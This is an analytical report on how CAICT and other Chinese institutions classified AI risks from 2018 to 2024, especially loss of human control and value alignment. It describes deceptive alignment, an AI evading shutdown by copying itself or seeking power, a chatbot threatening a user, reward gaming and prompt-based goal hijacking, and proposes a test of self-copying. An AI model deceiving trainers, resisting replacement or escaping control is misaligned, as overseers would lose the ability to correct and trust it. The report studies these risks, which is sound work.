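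In one proposal, CAICT did suggest dividing AI systems by how much they do on their own, into those that assist people, those that work together with people, and those that are fully autonomous. Each type would have three levels of risk, depending on the system's importance and the harm it could do, making nine classes in all. CAICT argued that existing laws mostly gave examples of risky systems and would struggle with new applications. But its own scheme, which could have been a good place to discuss human control, is only an outline. It doesn't explain where one type ends and the next begins, or what extra safeguards a fully autonomous system would need.

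Seven months earlier, in September 2021, a national committee on AI governance had gone further in an official document, the *新一代人工智能伦理规范* (Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence), which listed "controllable and trustworthy" among six basic requirements. Under that heading, the committee called for people to be able to stop an AI system at any time and for AI to always remain under human control. The norms do not explain how people might lose that control. CAICT's 2022 paper described the norms as a way to build ethics into the whole life of an AI system, but did not discuss the passage on human control.

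### What CAICT could now test, and what it left out

CAICT had a practical reason to prefer properties, because it could offer to test them. AIIA had already published its first assessments of commercial AI, which covered 16 systems from 11 companies. In April 2021, three months before the white paper, CAICT opened its first official "Trustworthy AI Evaluation" and invited companies to submit products. Sheehan expected the early tests to be crude because there was no agreed way to measure concepts such as explainability, but thought they could improve, as benchmarks had in other parts of AI research.

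The properties can also conflict. Li and colleagues cited research in which training a model to withstand attacks made it less accurate on ordinary data. CAICT acknowledged in 2022 that working on only one of stability, fairness or explainability could harm the others. A product might therefore do well on one test partly because its makers sacrificed a property that another test would measure.

The 2021 list left out two of the six categories from 2018, society and national security. Discrimination and loss of privacy are social harms, but they are also faults that an engineer can look for in a product. However, a system could have all five properties on the 2021 list and still cause unemployment or military danger.

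The 2022 paper restored some of the social risks. It also brought back national security, but as a reason to protect important AI systems from failure and attack. The older concern that AI could threaten the military balance or the political system did not return as a category. CAICT included press reports that an AI-controlled weapon had killed an Iranian nuclear scientist in November 2020, but listed the killing under social order.

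This doesn't mean that Chinese officials had stopped worrying about political and military risks. *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored* (Sheehan, 2022) described three approaches within the government. The Cyberspace Administration wrote rules for online algorithms, with particular attention to public opinion. The science ministry worked on ethics, and CAICT worked on testing and certification. That job gave CAICT good reason to concentrate on faults it could find in a product and to leave political and military dangers to others.

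## 2023: large models, value alignment and AI that is hard to control

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A year later, CAICT and the Chinese Academy of Sciences published a blue paper on governing the large models behind such products. They warned in the preface that AI's "autonomous evolution" (自主演化) was hard to control, and named value alignment (价值对齐) among the issues drawing the most attention. Neither concern had appeared in CAICT's earlier lists of risks.

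The team was also enthusiastic about large models, calling them forerunners of general AI with all-round abilities comparable to human intelligence. It did not repeat CAICT's 2021 advice to be cautious about general AI.

### Twelve risks

CAICT and the Chinese Academy of Sciences listed three risks from defects in the technology and three risks of harm to individuals, companies and society. The last column of the table below compares these risks with those in CAICT's reports from 2018 to 2022. The comparison is a judgement, because the two institutions did not mark which risks were new.

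| Heading | Risk | New with generative models? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical defects | Hallucination: the model invents facts | Yes |
| Technical defects | Emergence: abilities appear that nobody trained for | Yes |
| Technical defects | Attacks on models, and attacks that models help to carry out | Partly: prompts that get past a chatbot's filters are new |
| Individuals | Narrower information and biased answers | Partly: bias is old |
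| Individuals | Abuse that harms people's dignity; overreliance on AI | Partly: deepfakes are old |
| Individuals | Emotional AI, such as companion apps | Mostly |
| Companies | Leaks of private data and trade secrets | No, though chatbots add a new way to leak them |
| Companies | Copyright claims over training data and output | Mostly |
| Companies | Sensitive data sent to chatbot providers, sometimes abroad | Partly: cross-border data is an old concern |
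| Society | Job losses | No, though office work is now more exposed |
| Society | A wider digital divide | No, though the cost of large models adds to it |
| Society | Deepfakes and adversarial attacks that endanger the public | No |

The team explained that models hallucinate because they predict likely words, so a model can give a confident answer even when its prediction is uncertain. The team also worried that emotional AI might lead people to prefer an AI companion to a human partner, and that a machine could steer the values of someone who talks to it for years.

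Much of the rest updates older entries. The team cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI would strongly affect 46% of administrative work and 44% of legal work in the United States. It also cited Samsung, where semiconductor staff entered confidential data into ChatGPT several times within 20 days of getting access.

Some entries are oddly placed. The team listed the case of Jonathan Turley under malicious use. Turley, a law professor, found that ChatGPT had accused him of harassing students on a trip to Alaska that never took place. Nothing in the story suggests that anyone set out to harm him, so it would fit better under hallucination.

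The headings also include nothing broader than society. They leave out the military balance and the political system, which CAICT had listed in 2018, and political interference appears only as one use of deepfakes. Harm to humanity as a whole has no heading either, although the team mentioned that possibility under emergence.

### Autonomous evolution and emergence

Autonomous evolution comes up only once after the preface, in almost the same words, in a chapter on styles of regulation. The team listed it with two other difficulties for regulators, which were that AI changes quickly and that black boxes make it hard to hold anyone responsible. The team did not say what evolves or how, so the idea is only mentioned on the four-degree scale.

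The team used these difficulties to argue for "agile governance", in which regulators act early, allow trial and error, and revise the rules as they learn. This approach is sensible for chatbots that make mistakes, but weaker for an AI system that people cannot bring back under control, because regulators might not get another chance to get the rules right.

The team called emergence, the appearance of new abilities in larger models, uncontrollable because nobody could predict when it would happen. It gave the example of a user who deliberately provoked ChatGPT, which then threatened to publish the user's IP address and home location and damage their reputation.

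The team gave no source for this story, and it doesn't illustrate emergence very well. A chatbot trained on millions of online quarrels can write a threat without any surprising new ability. The example shows that developers had failed to prevent a bad answer, which is a different problem from failing to predict what a larger model will be able to do. Uncontrollable abilities therefore reached the second degree, because the team gave a cause but no good evidence for it.

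The team then raised a much larger risk. It said many AI researchers had warned that, without proper control, a powerful enough model might surpass human intelligence and become the dominant force on Earth, with catastrophic results. Again, the team only mentioned the risk, without naming any of the researchers or explaining how a model would get from one stage to the next.

"Loss of control" (失控) appears in a later chapter, on ethics. The team listed as a typical ethical risk that large models might exceed human control, and attributed most of this risk to emergence. CAICT had earlier used the term for polluting factories and faulty cars, so applying it to AI models themselves was a change.

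The blue paper made loss of control a category of risk (the second degree), but gave the term a much weaker meaning than it has in debates about AI that people cannot stop. It said that a model out of control would generate content that is ethically risky and does not follow human values. By that standard, a chatbot that tells a racist joke is out of control, even if its operator can switch it off.

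### What "value alignment" meant

In 2018 CAICT asked in a single sentence for AI to fit human values. In 2023 CAICT and the Chinese Academy of Sciences defined value alignment as a requirement that an AI system's abilities and behaviour agree with human values, real intentions, interests and ethical principles. CAICT now also had a set of techniques for value alignment.

This definition is broad enough to cover an AI system that pursues the wrong goal, such as the customer-service agent that closes complaints without solving them. The techniques, however, are mostly ways to get acceptable answers:

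- Before training, developers remove ethically risky material from the data.
- During training, they use human feedback and methods for interpreting the model.
- Once the model is in use, they test it with hostile prompts and filter its output.

The team gave most space to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI had used for ChatGPT and GPT-4. In the team's four-step description, developers first train a base model to predict correct outputs. Human trainers then rank several of the model's outputs by quality or correctness. Developers use the rankings to adjust the model through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, and then repeat the process.

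The team thought RLHF made answers more accurate, less biased and less harmful, but saw three limits. Human feedback was expensive to collect for more complex models, trainers disagreed because they had different values, and nobody knew how to keep AI systems in line with human values over the long term. The last limit comes closest to the worry about what goals an AI system might pursue, but the team wrote only one sentence about it.

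It didn't mention the more basic difficulty that trainers rank answers, and so can correct only what they see. Two customer-service models could give equally polite and accurate replies during training, even though one has learned to solve customers' problems and the other to produce whatever trainers like. Trainers would rank them equally, and the difference might show only later, when a reply could please a customer without helping.

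Interpretability, which aims to find out what happens inside a model, might help here. The team listed methods from a survey by American and Chinese researchers, including probing a model's internal representations and analyzing how its neurons activate, but did not propose using them to look for hidden or mistaken goals. It suggested that because large models can explain their reasoning in words, developers could require them to reason as a rational person would and so produce content that fits human values. However, a model's explanation can sound rational without accurately describing how the model reached its answer.

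The best evidence in the ethics chapter concerns an algorithm with the wrong objective, although the team did not present it that way. The team cited a 2019 study in *Science* of an algorithm that used past spending on care to predict the future medical needs of more than 100 million people. Less had been spent on Black patients because they had less access to care, so they had to be much sicker than other patients before the algorithm recommended extra help.

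The hospitals wanted to know which patients were ill, but the algorithm predicted which ones would be expensive to treat. This real case, which affected a great many patients, closely resembles the problem of a wrong objective function, which Wei and colleagues had raised in 2020 without evidence. The team drew a different lesson, that large models could learn prejudice from unbalanced or biased data. That is also true, but cleaner data would not have fixed an algorithm designed to predict cost instead of illness.

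The blue paper's examples of alignment work are just as broad. One is OpenAI's new alignment team, which had four years and 20% of the company's computing power to find a solution. The paper doesn't mention that OpenAI set up the team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Another example is a pair of datasets from the broadcaster Phoenix TV, meant to align AI with Chinese culture. CAICT also counted the European Parliament's proposed ban on real-time biometric identification as a sign that value alignment was entering policy, though such a ban limits what people do with AI and has little to do with the AI's own goals.

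"Alignment" in the blue paper therefore mostly means making output acceptable. The paper describes a mechanism for this, gives evidence and, in its next chapters, presents some tests. It also mentions alignment as a way to prevent AI systems from pursuing goals of their own, but does not develop the idea.

### Tools for "uncontrollability"

CAICT and the Chinese Academy of Sciences offered three kinds of tools for addressing the risks of "uncontrollability and misuse" (Ding's translation): filing before release, assessment throughout, and tracing afterwards. These tools address misuse much better than uncontrollability.

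To file an algorithm, a company describes its data, model and precautions, and submits a security self-assessment. The official assessments began with rules for online news in 2017, and the team acknowledged that their core starting point was concern about information content. To trace AI-generated content, companies can hide a watermark in a picture or use software to detect machine-written text, though OpenAI's detector caught only 26% of it. A watermark may help police find the source of a forged video, but operators can't use it to check whether a model will stop when ordered to.

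Benchmarks were a possible fourth tool, but most in China measured ability, using questions from school and professional exams. The team complained that there were too many competing standards and that developers inflated their scores. One model came tenth in the Chinese ranking SuperCLUE and near the top in a report by the consultancy IDC. CAICT had set up a platform to evaluate how well large models guard against safety and security risks, and AIIA was drafting methods to assess whether they were controllable and trustworthy. The blue paper gives no details of a test for control.

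It does mention one safeguard aimed directly at control, the "safety brakes" that Microsoft proposed in May 2023 for AI systems that run critical infrastructure. The team reported this as an example of companies' work on governance but did not recommend anything similar. It recommended a national platform to test models for adversarial attacks, backdoors and explainability, all subjects that CAICT had covered by 2021.

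### Deceptive alignment in the SenseTime report

The report on trustworthy large models appeared in December 2023 and has a different list. SenseTime and CAICT sorted risks by the part of the system in which they arise:

- **Framework.** The software used to build and run models has vulnerabilities. In September 2020, for example, researchers disclosed 24 in TensorFlow, two of them critical.
- **Data.** Training data may contain poisoned samples, private information, harmful material or bias.
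- **Model.** Attackers can manipulate a model with prompts, spelling mistakes can confuse it, and it can make bias in its data worse.
- **Generated content.** The output may be false, untraceable or contrary to mainstream social values.

The list has no entry for loss of control. It does include "goal hijacking" (目标劫持), but this means an attacker writing a prompt that makes the model ignore its original task and produce what the attacker wants.

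SenseTime and CAICT took mainstream values to rule out ethnic hatred, discrimination, pornography, terrorism, and politically or militarily sensitive material. A model that answered a banned political question helpfully and truthfully would therefore be badly aligned. RLHF was the main way to align models. In SenseTime's safety tests, testers asked hostile questions about subjects such as crime, privacy, ethics and politics, and the company fed the results back into this training. CAICT had also started work on a series of standards for large models, including one on trustworthiness. Alignment in the sense of acceptable output had clearly reached the fourth degree here.

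In the outlook at the end of the report, SenseTime and CAICT observed that RLHF depends on the quality and timeliness of human feedback. They also warned that a reward model might learn a deceptive strategy and achieve only "deceptive" alignment (“欺骗式”对齐). A reward model learns from human rankings and then scores the main model's answers during training.

SenseTime and CAICT wrote as if the reward model did the deceiving, so it isn't clear what they thought would go wrong. Their description doesn't neatly fit either of two kinds of failure. In one, the main model gives answers that the reward model scores highly whether or not they are right, such as long and confident ones. In the other, which is what AI safety researchers usually mean by "deceptive alignment", a model behaves well in training so that developers won't change it, then pursues a different goal later.

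They proposed an automated system that could align other models about as well as people can and more reliably. They wanted it to provide scalable oversight, meaning supervision that still works when a model's output is too large or too difficult for people to check alone. This was research advice, with no supporting experiment and no test for deception. It still counts only as "mentioned", although it gives a partial mechanism. But a report with CAICT's name on it did raise the possibility of deceptive AI in 2023, two years before the report dated 2025.

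SenseTime may have influenced the passage more than CAICT did. The company's 2023 ethics report, *商汤大模型伦理原则与实践白皮书*, opens with a letter on "three-dimensional alignment" in AI ethics, so SenseTime was already using the term.

### An ethics report without value alignment

In the same month, two other parts of the institute, its Intellectual Property and Innovation Development Centre and its Science and Technology Ethics Research Centre, published CAICT's *人工智能伦理治理研究报告（2023 年）* (2023), a report on the ethics of AI. The report does not use the term "value alignment", although the blue paper had presented value alignment as a key solution to ethical problems.

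| Subject | Blue paper, November | Trustworthy models, December | Ethics, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main division of risks | Technical defects; harm to individuals, companies and society | Framework, data, model, generated content | Development stage; application stage |
| False answers | Technical defect | Generated content | Mainly development |
| Job losses | Harm to society | Not listed | Application |
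| Value alignment | Key remedy for ethical risk | Training method and research problem | Absent |
| Loss of human control | Typical ethical risk | Not listed | Discussed as philosophy, not listed |

Some of these differences are only in classification, since all three teams worried about bias and false answers but put them under different headings. The disagreement about control is more serious. One team called loss of control a typical risk of large models, another left it out of a detailed list of risks, and a third discussed it without making it a category.

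The ethics team based its discussion on the "AI entity" (人工智能体), its term for a technical system that can imitate human decision-making and interact with people and its surroundings. It saw a shift from machines that people operate to machines that make decisions without a person "in the loop". CAICT wrote that such systems might create uncontrollable ethical risks between people and machines because they learn on their own and are hard to explain. It then discussed Asimov's laws and whether a machine could have consciousness or legal status.

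The team listed bias, privacy leaks, false information and unexplained decisions as practical risks at the development stage, and misuse, overreliance and disruption of education and employment as risks at the application stage. It returned to human control only for particular settings, such as medicine, where it cited draft rules from Beijing in August 2023 that would forbid AI to replace a doctor or write prescriptions automatically.

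The report also describes a rule that deals more directly with control. In October 2023 ten government departments issued measures for the ethical review of science and technology. The measures require a second review for certain projects, including highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or health. This rule, which CAICT reported but did not make, brought human oversight of autonomous systems to the fourth degree. CAICT had not explained how such a system might come to resist oversight, so its report would give a reviewer little guidance on what to look for.

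CAICT did not name any of the three 2023 reports as earlier work behind its 2025 report, though their ideas may still have reached its authors.

### How the language arrived

People in China were discussing value alignment well before the autumn of 2023. On 8 June, Liu (2023), a psychologist at Beijing Normal University, wrote that discussion of it was "in full swing" after the rapid development of ChatGPT and similar systems. In August, a conference in Harbin published Xiong's *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a Chinese survey of the field. China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative in October and Britain held the Bletchley summit on 1 and 2 November, so neither event can have introduced the term.

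The blue paper's citations on alignment were also mainly technical. It referred to ChatGPT, GPT-4, OpenAI's alignment team and the survey of interpretability methods. It cited an American executive order and the EU's draft law only to show that governments were taking up an idea that had begun outside government. SenseTime and CAICT likewise discussed alignment in terms of RLHF and OpenAI's attempt to use GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2.

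The blue paper's definition of value alignment has no footnote, and its sources are unknown. Chinese researchers offered several definitions at the time, which differed on the point that matters most here.

Xiong started from two arguments about goals. The first, "orthogonality", is that a system can combine high intelligence with almost any goal, so greater intelligence doesn't guarantee good aims. The second, "instrumental convergence", is that systems with very different goals would still find many of the same things useful, such as resources or protection from shutdown. Both lead directly to the problem of an AI system that resists its operators. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2024) made controllability one of the four aims of alignment in *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment*, a Chinese summary of a longer survey from October 2023.

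In *Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models*, Yi and Xie (2023), of Microsoft Research Asia, emphasised the ethical values and biases of large models. The blue paper is closer to their version. Their article is also on a website of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology, and the institute's laboratory co-wrote the blue paper. The team may well have read the article, but without a citation the resemblance doesn't prove that they did. It is safer to say that the argument about goals was available in Chinese three months before the blue paper came out, and that the team did not use it.

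CAICT took some wording from Chinese diplomacy. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) called for AI technology to become more secure, reliable, controllable and fair. The blue paper's preface attributes almost the same sentence to Xi Jinping and cites the Initiative by name. According to CAICT's ethics report, the BRICS countries had already agreed on the same four qualities in August 2023, before the Initiative. SenseTime and CAICT cited the Initiative on a different point, the equal right of all countries to develop and use AI.

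*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which China signed, would have been a natural source for the newer language. It warns of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", as quoted by Out-Law News, a legal news service. It also encourages developers of the most advanced AI to be open about their plans to prevent "misuse and issues of control".

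CAICT's reports did not use either passage. The blue paper's summary of the Bletchley Declaration, in a chapter on British policy, covers the danger of serious or catastrophic harm and the need for countries to cooperate, but omits the sentence on control and alignment. SenseTime and CAICT summarised the declaration as a commitment to human-centred, trustworthy and responsible AI. The ethics report does not mention it. CAICT returned to the declaration in 2024, so it may have had more influence later, perhaps because China's signature made it easier for a state institute to use such language.

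The timing doesn't quite rule out an effect in 2023. SenseTime and CAICT began work in September, before the summit, but revised their report until December. The blue paper came out about three weeks after the declaration. Someone could have added a passage on control late, but there is no sign of this in the citations.

Chinese policy is the best-documented source for "controllable". The ethics report traces it through three documents that predate ChatGPT: a 2017 national plan whose goals included better ways to assess and manage AI's risks, 2019 principles that called for secure and controllable AI, and 2021 ethical norms under which people should always be able to stop an AI system.

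The origin of the blue paper's claim that models might exceed human control is harder to establish. The team could have drawn on Chinese policy on human control, but it explained the danger by citing emergence and warnings from unnamed AI researchers. One well-known warning was the open letter of March 2023, in which Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and more than a thousand others called for a pause in developing AI more advanced than GPT-4. They also asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. SenseTime and CAICT cited the letter twice. The second time, they linked the call for a pause to public unease about poor training data, prompt attacks and hallucination, and left out the question about control.

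## December 2024: risks inside the system and risks from its use

In 2023 three teams at CAICT published reports that categorized AI risks differently and disagreed about whether to include loss of control. The AI Institute, which had written none of those reports, published the AI Risk Governance Report in December 2024. It used its own scheme, which divided risks into those inside an AI system and those that come from using it.

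The report came out five months after the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety. CAICT cited that decision but wrote mainly for companies. It argued that industry had to do more because laws change slowly, AI products cross borders, and many firms may contribute to a single product. The report's opening figures are mostly about misuse. Stanford's AI Index counted 123 serious cases of AI misuse in 2023, a nearly twentyfold increase since 2013, and the Chinese security company Qi'anxin reported a 3,000% rise in deepfake fraud in 2023.

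### Inherent and derived risks

CAICT had already used the word "inherent" (内生) in its 2020 framework. In 2024 CAICT sorted inherent risks by the part of the system in which they arise:

- **Data.** Poisoned or harmful training data and careless labelling lead to bad output. Data that nobody has cleaned can also expose private information.
- **Algorithms and models.** A model may have trillions of parameters, so even experts struggle to explain its answers or decide who is to blame when it does harm. Attackers can mislead it with prompts and altered inputs, or steal its parameters.
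- **Software and infrastructure.** Attackers can plant backdoors in the hardware, networks and software that support a model. In October 2024 several open-source AI projects turned out to have security holes, some of which could let an outsider run code remotely.

The other half of the scheme, derived risks (衍生), is sorted by who suffers:

- **Individuals and organisations.** People give away secrets by typing them into AI services. Criminals use AI for fraud, as in a Hong Kong deepfake case of February 2024 that involved HK$200 million.
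- **State and society.** False information can sway public opinion and threaten political security, and AI will remove some jobs while creating others.
- **Humanity.** Training large models uses a great deal of energy and adds to carbon emissions. People could also misuse AI to help make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

One incident can belong in both halves because they follow different principles. Suppose a hospital trains a chatbot on patient records without removing the names, and the chatbot later recites a record to a stranger. The fault in the data is an inherent risk, and the harm to the patient is a derived one. CAICT wrote that inherent risks extend into derived ones as people interact with AI.

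Derived risks also include harm from AI that has no defect, such as deepfake software used for fraud or a program that replaces a clerk. CAICT had struggled in 2018 to fit such cases into its argument that technical risks spread into society, and the new scheme handles them better.

The blue paper of 2023 had a similar division, but neither it nor the 2018 paper had a heading for harm to humanity.

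### What happened to the 2018 categories

The table compares the six categories in DigiChina's translation of the 2018 paper with the December 2024 scheme. CAICT did not publish a comparison, so the matches are this report's judgement.

| 2018 category | Place in 2024 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Inherent: software and infrastructure | Kept, but criminal uses of AI moved to individuals and organisations |
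| Data | Inherent: data | Kept, but leaks through what users type became a derived risk |
| Algorithm | Inherent: algorithms and models | Kept, with prompt attacks and theft of models added |
| Information | Derived: individuals and organisations; state and society | Split between the two levels; illegal output is also a result of bad training data |
| Society: unemployment | Derived: state and society | Kept, in milder words |
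| Society: ethics and morality | Derived: individuals and organisations | Cut to a passing mention |
| Society: injury to people | None | Dropped |
| National security: political system | Derived: state and society | Kept, merged with public opinion |
| National security: military | None | Dropped; misuse of weapons technology is the nearest entry |
| None | Derived: humanity | New: energy use, and weapons of mass destruction |

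Three of the four technical categories survived almost intact. Content lost its separate heading, probably because generative models had made it relevant nearly everywhere.

CAICT's omission of physical injury is more surprising, since its earlier reports often mention car crashes and faulty machines. By 2024 CAICT seems to have had chatbots in mind, although it named robots as a field of rapid progress.

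The report mentions automated warfare only when it summarises an article by foreign and Chinese scientists. Its limited attention to military risk is easier to explain, because a company can do very little about an arms race, whereas it can filter political falsehoods out of a chatbot's answers.

The new entry on weapons rests on one example, OpenAI's o1 model of September 2024. CAICT reported that OpenAI had admitted that the danger of misuse had increased significantly, and that the model had the highest level of risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters. CAICT overstated the risk level, since OpenAI rated the model a medium risk in this area, though that was the highest rating it had given any model.

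### Three mentions of loss of control

The Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), occurs three times in the text of the report. Two of these uses are attributed to other sources, a 2023 Brookings Institution article on generative AI and the Bletchley Declaration.

CAICT used the Brookings article to show why companies need to share information. When one company builds a model and another adapts it and puts it into other software, neither understands the whole product, which makes errors and loss of control more likely. This reasonably explains why complicated software malfunctions, but it is unrelated to the risk of an AI system that resists its operators.

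CAICT used the term in its own voice only once, in the introduction to its two-part scheme. It wrote that "loss of control or wrong decisions" (失控或错误决策) may occur while a system is running, and that these inherent problems lead to operational risks. It added that derived problems such as invasion of privacy and discrimination might lead to more harmful risks as the use of AI spreads.

CAICT did not define "operational risk", but it most likely meant a breakdown, as it had when it wrote about polluting factories and faulty cars. Banks use the term for losses that come from failures of systems, procedures or staff, which would include a payment system going down for an afternoon. An AI system that had copied itself to servers its owner couldn't reach would be more serious. If CAICT had meant that sort of event, the comparison with privacy would also make little sense, because CAICT would have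 ranked a biased hiring program above an AI system that nobody can stop.

The term does not appear again in the scheme after this clause, either among the risks in data, models, software and infrastructure or among the derived risks. Both dangers at the level of humanity come from human decisions, to spend energy on training and to misuse a model to make a weapon. The scheme has no category for catastrophic harm that begins with the AI system's own behaviour.

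There is a good case for treating loss of control as an inherent problem, because if a system has learned the wrong goal, the cause lies in its training, regardless of who uses it later. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), an interim report that governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit, similarly put loss of control under malfunctions, next to bias and products that don't work as users expect.

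But the interim report also gave the subject its own heading and described the possible result for society. CAICT could have done the same, since its scheme allowed one problem to be listed as both an inherent and a derived risk. Leaks of private data, for example, are an inherent risk when they come from training data and a derived risk when they come from careless users. CAICT could have listed a mistaken goal under algorithms and models, and the harm from a system that escaped human control under humanity.

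On the four-degree scale, loss of control is therefore only mentioned here, whereas the blue paper made it a risk category. The blue paper came from another institute and was partly for policymakers, so this difference doesn't show that CAICT had become less worried in the meantime.

### Warnings from abroad

CAICT's strongest statement about loss of control is in its survey of international opinion, where it reported the Bletchley Declaration's warning that misuse of frontier models, or unintended loss of control over them, could bring serious or even catastrophic risks. It added that Britain's AI Safety Institute treated the autonomy of such models as a core risk.

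CAICT used both examples to argue that the world was thinking further ahead about AI, which it presented as progress. In its own voice, it said only that the risks were hard to predict and that AI's abilities might exceed what people currently understood. It did not say whether it shared the worry about control.

As in 2023, CAICT left out the declaration's link between control and alignment. The text of the 2024 report does not contain the Chinese word for alignment (对齐), although the 2023 blue paper presented value alignment as a main remedy for ethical risk.

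The interim report described loss of control as a situation in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain AI systems, even when they are clearly causing harm. It reported broad agreement that the AI of the time was not capable of causing this. Experts disagreed about how plausible it was in future, when it might happen and how hard it would be to prevent. Some thought that successful efforts to build autonomous AI could lead to it.

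CAICT left all of this out and instead summarised the part of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* on factors that contribute to many risks at once. Some are technical: developers cannot make AI systems reliable or see how they work inside, and AI agents may act with less supervision. Others are social, such as slow regulation and competition that gives companies a reason to release products too early. CAICT called these factors the root of AI's risks, but the original report says only that they make several risks more likely or more severe.

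The factor about agents comes close to the question of control, so CAICT did not remove that question entirely. But the footnote leads to a Chinese version of the executive summary, and the English summary has a whole paragraph on loss of control, so the team very probably had that paragraph available. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sat on the document's expert panel, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University were among its senior advisers, so it was not a purely Western document.

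*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), an article in *Science*, names three kinds of risk in its abstract: large-scale social harm, malicious use, and "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". CAICT's summary covers the first two by mentioning injustice, instability, automated warfare and crime, but it similarly leaves out the loss of human control.

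The omission could be an accident. CAICT's footnote for the article links to a Tencent news page, where the omission may have started. However, Tsinghua's school of public policy had published a full Chinese translation, and Yao was one of the three Turing Award winners who co-wrote the article.

The Bletchley Declaration was the only one of these three texts that governments, including China's, had signed. A state institute may have found it easier to repeat a warning from governments than to endorse one from scientists. If so, the mention of catastrophic loss of control is better evidence of what CAICT felt free to quote than of what its researchers believed.

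### The procedure for companies

The second half of the report sets out a procedure for companies. They first set up a risk team, train staff and vet suppliers, and then identify, assess and respond to risks. CAICT said that it had drawn on international experience to design the procedure, but the procedure never mentions loss of control, despite the warnings CAICT had just summarised.

A company identifies inherent risks by looking for poisoned data, testing its models with altered inputs, checking software for backdoors and watching for people who hijack its computing power. A red team imitates real attackers, and a blue team tries to keep them out. CAICT acknowledged that tests miss many attacks and wanted companies to keep monitoring for new ones.

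These steps assume that the opponent is a person. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which succeeded the interim report a month after CAICT's publication, explained that a company would also have to find out whether an AI system can undermine human control and whether it would do so, since loss of control requires both. The system might do so because someone designed it that way, or because a technical problem led to behaviour nobody intended.

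A test for this would need two parts. Engineers could give an agent access to a practice network and check whether it can copy itself to another machine. They could then tell it that a newer model will replace it tomorrow, and see whether it tries to copy itself. A red team that imitates hackers would have no reason to do either. CAICT's closest advice is to install software that detects abnormal behaviour, which might flag an agent copying files at night. But CAICT gave this advice for derived risks and did not say what behaviour to look for.

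For the assessment stage, CAICT asked companies to identify the possible losses from every risk, including financial loss, harm to reputation, legal penalties, and damage to social order and ethics. It also asked them to estimate how likely each risk was, then compare its seriousness with the level of risk they were prepared to accept.

This method works for familiar accidents. If a company expects a data leak about once in ten years and each leak costs 2 million yuan, the average cost is 200,000 yuan a year, and the company can decide how much protection is worth buying. (These figures are illustrative; CAICT gave none.) Loss of control has no past cases from which to calculate a frequency, and most of the damage might fall on people outside the company. A firm that followed the method in good faith could easily produce a meaningless number or leave the risk out.

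The response stage is more useful. CAICT told companies to consider postponing or cancelling deployment when they couldn't quickly reduce a serious risk, so a company that did suspect its agent of evading control would have a clear reason not to release it. CAICT allowed companies to accept minor risks, and to insure against risks that would cost a lot of money but do little social harm.

Cancelling a release does not prevent harm that a model could cause earlier, while staff are training it or using it internally. CAICT reported that 16 companies had promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to pause development as well as deployment when risks became too great, but it did not include this broader rule in its own procedure.

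The procedure also does not require that people be able to stop a system, although it calls for emergency plans and lists "controllable and reliable" first among the five principles it adopted from the 2021 white paper. In the industry alliance's earlier draft pledge, a controllable system was one that people could take over promptly, but the 2024 text is not that specific.

CAICT later worked with 22 universities, research institutes and companies to write an industry standard for this kind of risk management. Song (2026) reported in *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度* that the standard was due to take effect on 1 November 2026 and has four levels of risk. A case counts as severe if, for example, it shuts down an organisation's key business or leaks its critical data. Companies must use "value alignment" to reduce harmful output. The standard treats this as a matter of reliability and makes controllability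 a separate requirement. Song listed out-of-control agents, hallucination, bias and privacy leaks among the risks that had emerged by 2026.

### The AI Governance Blue Book

CAICT published another document at the end of 2024, the Blue Book on Artificial Intelligence Governance (2024), which may have dealt with control differently. *AI for Good Innovate for Impact*, from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, lists the industry ministry as the Blue Book's author and CAICT as its publisher, and links to a CAICT page dated 27 December.

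The preface to CAICT's 2025 report credits the Blue Book and the 2021 white paper for its general view of governance, and the Risk Governance Report and the AI Security Framework for its work with industry. The Blue Book was therefore probably more political than the Risk Governance Report, and better suited to covering dangers that no single company can manage.

Neither reference shows whether it discussed loss of control or, if it did, what the term meant. The Risk Governance Report's omission of loss of control is therefore good evidence of what CAICT asked of companies in 2024, but weaker evidence of what CAICT told the ministry.

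### Where TC260 put uncontrollable AI

On 9 September 2024, three months before CAICT's report, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* to put the Global AI Governance Initiative into practice. Like CAICT's report, the framework separated inherent risks from risks in AI's applications. It divided the application risks into risks to cyberspace, the real world, people's thinking and ethics.

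Uncontrollable AI is the last of the 26 risks and is listed under ethics. TC260 warned that a future AI system might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. This is much more specific than CAICT's clause, and it presents the AI system itself as the actor. TC260 did not explain why a system would behave like this and cited no evidence, so the idea reached the second degree but not the third.

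The framework also lists loss of control in the ordinary sense under real-world risks, where improper use or an outside attack could cause it in self-driving cars, medical systems or power supplies. TC260 had thus separated two meanings of the term that CAICT's reports tended to conflate.

Ethics is an odd category for the larger danger, although China's 2021 ethical norms and the blue paper set precedents for the choice. The heading also covers discrimination and changes in people's views on work and having children. It is in the half of the framework on applications, which implies that the problem starts when someone puts AI to use, but a system could copy itself out of a laboratory before it had any users.

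The category in which TC260 placed uncontrollable AI affected the remedy it proposed. At the end of the framework, TC260 matched each risk with technical measures. Its only measure for uncontrollable AI was that systems in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive fields should have efficient emergency controls. That might help a power company shut down a faulty system, but it wouldn't cover a developer whose experimental model had no connection to any of those fields.

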